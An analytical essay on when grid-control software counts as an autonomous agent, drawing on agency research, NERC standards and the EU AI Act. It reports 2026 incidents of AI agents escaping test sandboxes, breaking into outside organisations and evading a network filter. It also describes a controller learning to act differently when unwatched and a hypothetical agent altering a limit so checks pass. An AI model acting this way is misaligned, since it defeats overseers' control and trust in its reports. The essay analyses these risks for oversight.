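When nobody approves an action at the time, people have usually decided much of what the system may do beforehand. ERCOT's staff set the highest cost that dispatch may incur to respect a line limit. A battery's owner chooses how much risk the bidding software may take, and a driver chooses when the car must be ready.

The person who chooses a fixed rule can work out what it will do. For a learned component, people choose the data, the reward and the limits, and training determines the action. Shi and colleagues wrote the reward for their voltage controller, but nobody chose to have it move all 17 tap changers, and they found out that it did so by testing it. They were still responsible for this behavior because they could change the reward, which they later did.

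Fixed rules can also produce a result that nobody chose. In Virginia, 1,260 MW of data centre load left the grid at the same moment because dozens of people had each made a sensible choice about one building.

A person's approval doesn't necessarily mean that the person made the decision. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation has the authority to decide but leaves the choice to the software, and this over-reliance is hard to detect from a log that records only approvals.

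### Three meanings of "autonomous"

People call a system autonomous because it acts without approval, because it learns from data, or because it pursues goals beyond its assigned task. A system can have any one of these properties without the others. A protection relay acts without approval but does not learn from data, while PJM's load-forecasting model is learned from data and only produces a forecast. Google's cooling controller both learned from data and acted without approval, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it pursued any goal except lower energy use.

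Each property requires a different precaution. If a system acts without approval, its owner needs to limit how much it can change before someone notices a mistake. If it learns from data, the owner needs to test it in conditions the data don't cover. If it had goals beyond its assigned task, the owner would need to restrict what it can access, because a limit on megawatts wouldn't stop a program from editing its own logs.

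"Agent" is an equally loose term. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) draws on a 1995 distinction by the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings between a weak and a stronger notion of agency. In the weak sense, an agent operates on its own, interacts with other agents, responds in time to what it perceives and takes the initiative in pursuing a goal. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation.

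Battery bidding software arguably meets the whole weak definition, if trading against other programs counts as interaction, so the weak definition is a poor guide to danger. The stronger definition is more relevant but hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to find an intention in a neural network. Two groups of researchers, each including people from DeepMind, have proposed definitions based on what a system does or would do.

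### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses actions if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it, so it counts as an agent.

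Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, and because of ice it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two chances swap. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left, and this adaptation is the evidence of agency.

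The formal version distinguishes events, such as the mouse's position, from the mechanisms that produce them, which here include the slipperiness of the ice. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and records whether the system's decision rule changes. To tell a goal from a means, the experimenter also cuts the link between them. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the ice, so position was only a means.

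Kenton and colleagues discuss two cases close to grid control, a thermostat and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The trained policy is similar. Its weights are frozen after training and it generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

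A dispatch optimiser does surprisingly well on this test. In the two-plant example, a line limit holds the cheap western plant to 500 MW. Suppose a new line opens, and only half of the plant's power still flows over the limited line. Once engineers enter the new shift factor of 0.5, the optimiser schedules the plant for all 700 MW the city needs. If they forget to enter it, the schedule stays at 500 MW, but the mouse, too, can't respond to a change until it finds out about it.

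A frozen rerouting policy does worse, although it is the newer technology. For example, it may have learned to open a certain busbar switch when a line is overloaded. If engineers then rewire the substation so that opening the switch adds to the overload, the policy will still open it unless its observations show the new wiring. The program that won the 2020 rerouting competition is a mixed case. Its neural network would still propose opening the switch, but the program tests each proposal in a simulator and would reject this one if the simulator had been updated with the new wiring.

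A language-model agent may adapt to a change without retraining, because people can describe the change to it in words. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans are easy to test for the same reason. Kroposki's alarm prototype offers to restart a data link when a substation stops sending measurements. If staff told such a tool that the restart command now disconnected the substation, a capable model would probably stop offering it. This needs to be tested, since PNNL warns that language models do not always follow instructions.

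### Is a goal the best explanation of what it does?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A device explanation maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An agent explanation names a goal and assumes the system mostly picks the best action for it. They start by treating the two as equally likely and then apply Bayes' rule:

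P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability that the agent explanations, taken together, gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device explanations.

They tested the method on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons, any of which could be its goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. When it went straight to one balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It was still classed as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. When it moved randomly, the probability that it was a device was 92 per cent.

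Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case of an agent, because its rule and its goal take about equally long to describe. A generator's governor is also a borderline case, since its rule, P = u − Δf/R, is no longer than its goal, "hold the frequency near nominal". Orseau and colleagues see a stronger case for calling the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, an agent, even when it doesn't search ahead. Describing how it reacts to the board takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is a very short description.

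A rerouting policy might also look like an agent. Suppose its network has 100,000 weights of 16 bits each, so listing them takes 1.6 million bits. If describing its goal takes 5,000 bits and recording every departure from the best action takes another 500,000, the agent explanation is about 1.1 million bits shorter. In one version of the method, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior weight, so the agent explanation would have far more weight.

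A controller can look like an agent until an engineer examines it closely and finds a short rule that copies its policy. Thayer and Overbye found that their trained 14-bus voltage controller used only two of its 3,125 possible combinations of set points. A rule for choosing between those two explains the controller adequately as a device, and it could be shorter than a statement of the controller's goal.

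The answer also depends on what a device explanation may contain. If it may include a general planning program, any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding the length of that program, and most of the 1.1 million bits disappear. Orseau and colleagues discuss counting computing time as well as length to reduce this problem. They call their definition relative because it depends on the observer's knowledge and abilities. They tested it only in the maze and did not check whether its classifications match people's judgments.

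Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison fails for systems with few actions, because a single yes-or-no choice is too short to compress. Many grid devices, including relays and switched capacitors, have this few actions. They also object that the comparison considers only what a system did. A capacitor left connected for years might happen to suit the local voltage throughout, and its record would look as purposeful as a controller's. Changing the network would reveal the difference, because the capacitor would stay connected regardless.

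### Where the tests give awkward answers

Neither group applied its definition to grid software. Doing so gives roughly these results.

| System | Adapts by itself? | Adapts with its training or design process? | Agent or device explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's load forecast | No | Yes, towards accuracy | Unclear, because it depends on what the observer knows about load |
| ERCOT's dispatch optimiser | Yes, if engineers update its data | Yes | Agent, by the length of a planning program |
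| Frozen rerouting policy | No | Yes | Agent, unless a short rule reproduces it |
| Language-model agent | Probably, if someone describes the change | Yes | Agent over a long task, unclear for a single answer |

The dispatch optimiser can more reasonably be called an agent than a neural network can, although it is a twenty-year-old design with no learned components. It pursues a goal in the sense that it finds the cheapest schedule for any network that engineers describe to it. Because that goal is written out in full, the optimiser is easier to supervise than a controller whose aim has to be inferred.

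A critic could reply that the opening of the new line changed only the optimiser's input, not its rule for turning inputs into schedules. Kenton and colleagues accept that such labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. A modeller will find adaptation if they treat the shift factor as part of how the world works, but may not if they treat it as ordinary data.

Whether a controller with a frozen policy adapts depends on the period considered. Diao and colleagues retrained their Jiangsu controller twice a week, so it was a fixed function over an afternoon, but the retraining process adapted it about eight times a month. It trained on a power flow program, so it would have responded to a change in the real network only after someone entered that change in the program's data. Both periods matter for safety, because the frozen controller can fail on an afternoon with unfamiliar conditions,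 and retraining can carry a bad incentive into every later version.

The Jiangsu controller was trained with soft actor-critic, a method in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Kenton and colleagues show that modelling only the critic as a decision-maker leads to the conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings, while modelling the whole system shows that it is. A supplier could therefore say truthfully that one component only predicts and the other only acts on those predictions, even though together they control a city's voltage.

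The test can also make a system look more like an agent than it is, as load forecasting shows. Retraining a forecasting model on load that demand response has lowered makes its new forecasts depend on how the grid reacted to earlier ones. Kenton and colleagues treat a similar dependence in a content recommender as a sign of goal-directed influence on its users. But a recommender picks content to raise predicted clicks, while ordinary training doesn't reward a forecasting model for changing the load.

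The earlier example with 98 GW of capacity shows what steering would look like. A forecast of 100 GW triggers demand response, which cuts load to 97 GW, while a forecast of 97 GW does not, and load reaches 100 GW. Both forecasts are therefore wrong by 3 GW. A controller rewarded for accuracy after the event would forecast just over 98 GW. A forecast of 98.1 GW, for example, would still trigger demand response and would be wrong by only 1.1 GW. Forecasts that cluster just above the level at which staff act would be a reason to investigate, whereas errors that swing back and forth suggest careless use of data.

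Software that refuses an order can also look like an agent. *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026) describes a demonstration on a virtual copy of a substation. An operator told the software to open a disconnector, a switch that isolates equipment but isn't built to interrupt a heavy current. The software refused because a circuit breaker had to open first. Ordinary interlocks have long blocked the same mistake, but this software took the rule from the utility's written procedures, without an engineer coding it. If it missed an exception for emergencies, it could block a necessary action, so it matters who can overrule it and how quickly.

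Knuckey also wants grid AI to give the same answer to the same question under the same conditions. This makes software easier to test, but a frozen policy already meets the requirement and can still open the wrong switch whenever those conditions recur.

### Why emergent agency is unlikely in grid optimisers

Emergent agency requires a goal beyond the assigned task, so a system can pass either test without having it. The dispatch optimiser's goal is the one people wrote. Three features of grid optimisers and learned controllers make any other goal unlikely.

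These systems receive a narrow range of inputs. Grid Mind's training data, for example, describe voltages, phase angles and power flows, not the staff who might switch it off. A controller that never encountered a shutdown during training has had no opportunity to learn to avoid one.

Their possible actions are also fixed in advance. The 14-bus controller can choose one of five voltages for each of five generators. Some of those choices are harmful, but none falsifies a measurement, copies the program to another computer or changes a password.

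Their horizons are usually short too. Kenton and colleagues cite the worry that agents may seek resources or self-preservation because these help with almost any goal. The benefits of such behaviour come later, and reinforcement learning discounts later rewards by a factor γ for every step. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.95, a reward an hour away keeps 54 per cent of its value, but a reward a day away keeps only 0.95²⁸⁸, or about 0.4 millionths. A controller trained this way gains practically nothing by preparing for the next day. Designers choose γ, though, and at 0.999 a reward a day away keeps 75 per cent of its value.

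These features do not prevent unwelcome surprises. Abada and Lambin's simulated battery programs received only past prices and still arrived at high prices. Each program was maximising its surplus, as its designers had specified, so the bad collective result came from programs doing their assigned task.

Letting staff override a narrow controller during training can change what it learns to do. Kenton and colleagues show that when a human can override a learning system's decisions, the system's best policy generally depends on how the overriding works. Suppose a rerouting controller receives a reward of 100 for splitting a substation, 0 if staff block the split, and 60 for changing generators' output. If staff block half the splits during training, the average reward for splitting is 50, and the controller learns to change generators' output. If they block only a fifth, the average is 80,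 and it learns to split the substation.

Now suppose staff block half the controller's substation splits by day but none at night, and its inputs include the time of day. Training will teach it to change generation by day and split substations at night. It would then appear to wait until nobody was checking, although it has no concept of being checked. Leaving overrides out of the training data would remove the incentive. Comparing the controller's day and night actions under otherwise identical conditions would reveal the pattern.

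### General-purpose agents and the incidents of 2026

The argument from narrow design is much weaker for a language-model agent with general tools. The agent's input can be any text, including emails and instructions about its own supervision. If it can write and run code, nobody can list its possible actions in advance. It may also work for hours towards one objective, which gives it time to take steps that help only later.

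AI laboratories had several incidents of this kind in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the main motive was to learn how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The Press Trust of India reported that in September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot.

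The Hugging Face break-in is a better candidate for emergent agency than anything known from a grid. The agents went outside the test and, if METR is right about their motive, did so because they stood to gain from it. A counterfactual trial in the spirit of Kenton and colleagues could strengthen that judgement. Testers could repeat the task but give the agents the scoring rules from the start. If the break-ins stopped, that would suggest the agents had broken in to get the rules. If they continued at the same rate, a better explanation would be that the agents poorly understood the test's boundaries.

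Much of this does not apply to the tools in today's control rooms. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents began in tests or training runs, several of which involved hacking, and the agents had the means to run attacks. Genie's publicly known outputs, by contrast, are reports, answers and alerts. The incidents also give no failure rate that anyone could apply to outage review.

The failure of isolation does apply to grid control. The laboratories believed they had confined their agents, just as the Polish grid company presumably believed its private mobile network kept outsiders away from a heat-and-power plant. A utility that gives an agent a sandbox (a closed computing environment) should test whether the agent can get out, using a model at least as capable as the one it plans to run. It should repeat the test after each upgrade, because the new model may escape a sandbox that contained the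 old one.

Pressure to complete a task also applies to grid work. EPRI's Raphson runs batches of simulations and fixes basic problems when they fail. Suppose a simulation reports a voltage of 1.08 per unit against a limit of 1.05. If an agent raised the limit to 1.10 in the input file, the simulation would pass, and the engineer might read that no violations had occurred. Nobody has reported Raphson doing this. Storing the limits in a file the agent can read but not change would prevent it.

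An AI agent that no grid company installed can also harm a grid. An agent that strays from a hacking test could find internet-facing devices like those the attackers used to get into Poland's wind and solar farms. No public report seems to connect the 2026 incidents with grid equipment, but those incidents make unprotected substations a somewhat greater risk, even for owners who use no AI.

### Operators' authority under NERC's standards

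North American rules assign responsibility to organisations, whatever software they use. NERC's standard TOP-001-6, *Transmission Operations*, requires each transmission operator to maintain reliability in its area "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". Balancing authorities, which match supply to demand in an area, have the same duty. Reliability coordinators, which oversee larger regions, also have it, according to NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions*.

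Companies that receive an Operating Instruction must comply unless that is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If they can't comply, they must tell whoever issued it. Commercial preference is not an exception. If the standard covers a company running a battery in Texas, that company could not ignore an instruction to discharge just because its software forecast a higher price in an hour.

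The standard covers generator operators and distribution providers as well as the two kinds of grid operator. It does not cover data centres or companies that only manage car chargers. When 3,800 MW of data centre load left PJM's grid in July 2026, PJM restored the balance through power stations, which have to follow its instructions.

NERC does not require a person to approve each action, because such a requirement would rule out automatic generation control. But its glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. If a language-model agent composed and sent an order by itself, the recipient could argue that the order wasn't an Operating Instruction and that they had no duty to obey it. A utility that wanted to automate such orders would have to settle this question first.

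Control-room staff must also have the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control, monitoring and communication equipment. If a learned tool is part of that equipment, a supplier could not take it offline for an update during a storm unless the staff approved. This authority does not include a general right to switch off any AI tool, which would have to come from the employer's own procedures. The standard also requires an assessment of grid conditions at least every 30 minutes, so a utility that relied on a learned tool for that assessment would need another way to do it when the tool failed.

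### Electricity supply under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates a system according to its intended use. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is meant to be a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission explains that the failure of such a component could endanger people's lives and health and appreciably disrupt social and economic activity.

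The Act's category of safety components covers less of the grid than its wording might suggest. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a guide from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A machine-learning relay that disconnects endangered equipment would probably qualify if the grid could run without it. A machine-learning dispatch program might not qualify, because a grid can't run without dispatch, even though the program's failure could do more damage than the relay's.

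Outage review tools may also be exempt under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, which covers some systems that only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. CAISO describes Genie's role this way. A European version of Genie that could approve outages itself would have a much weaker claim to the exemption. The Act does not treat rules written entirely by people as AI, so the protection settings that disconnected Spanish solar plants in 2025 would have been outside its scope.

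These readings are provisional because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also says its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. New York's order to utilities takes effect sooner, but it calls for inventories and policies and sets no design requirements.

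From December 2027, Article 14 will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against over-reliance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context, but the article does not require approval of every action.

For a learned voltage controller that acts every five minutes, oversight could mean an engineer who watches the results and can return the generators to their previous settings. A learned relay would act within tens of milliseconds, so a stop button could prevent only its next action. Overseeing the relay would mainly require fixed limits, testing before it went into service, and someone with the authority to disconnect it after the first mistake.
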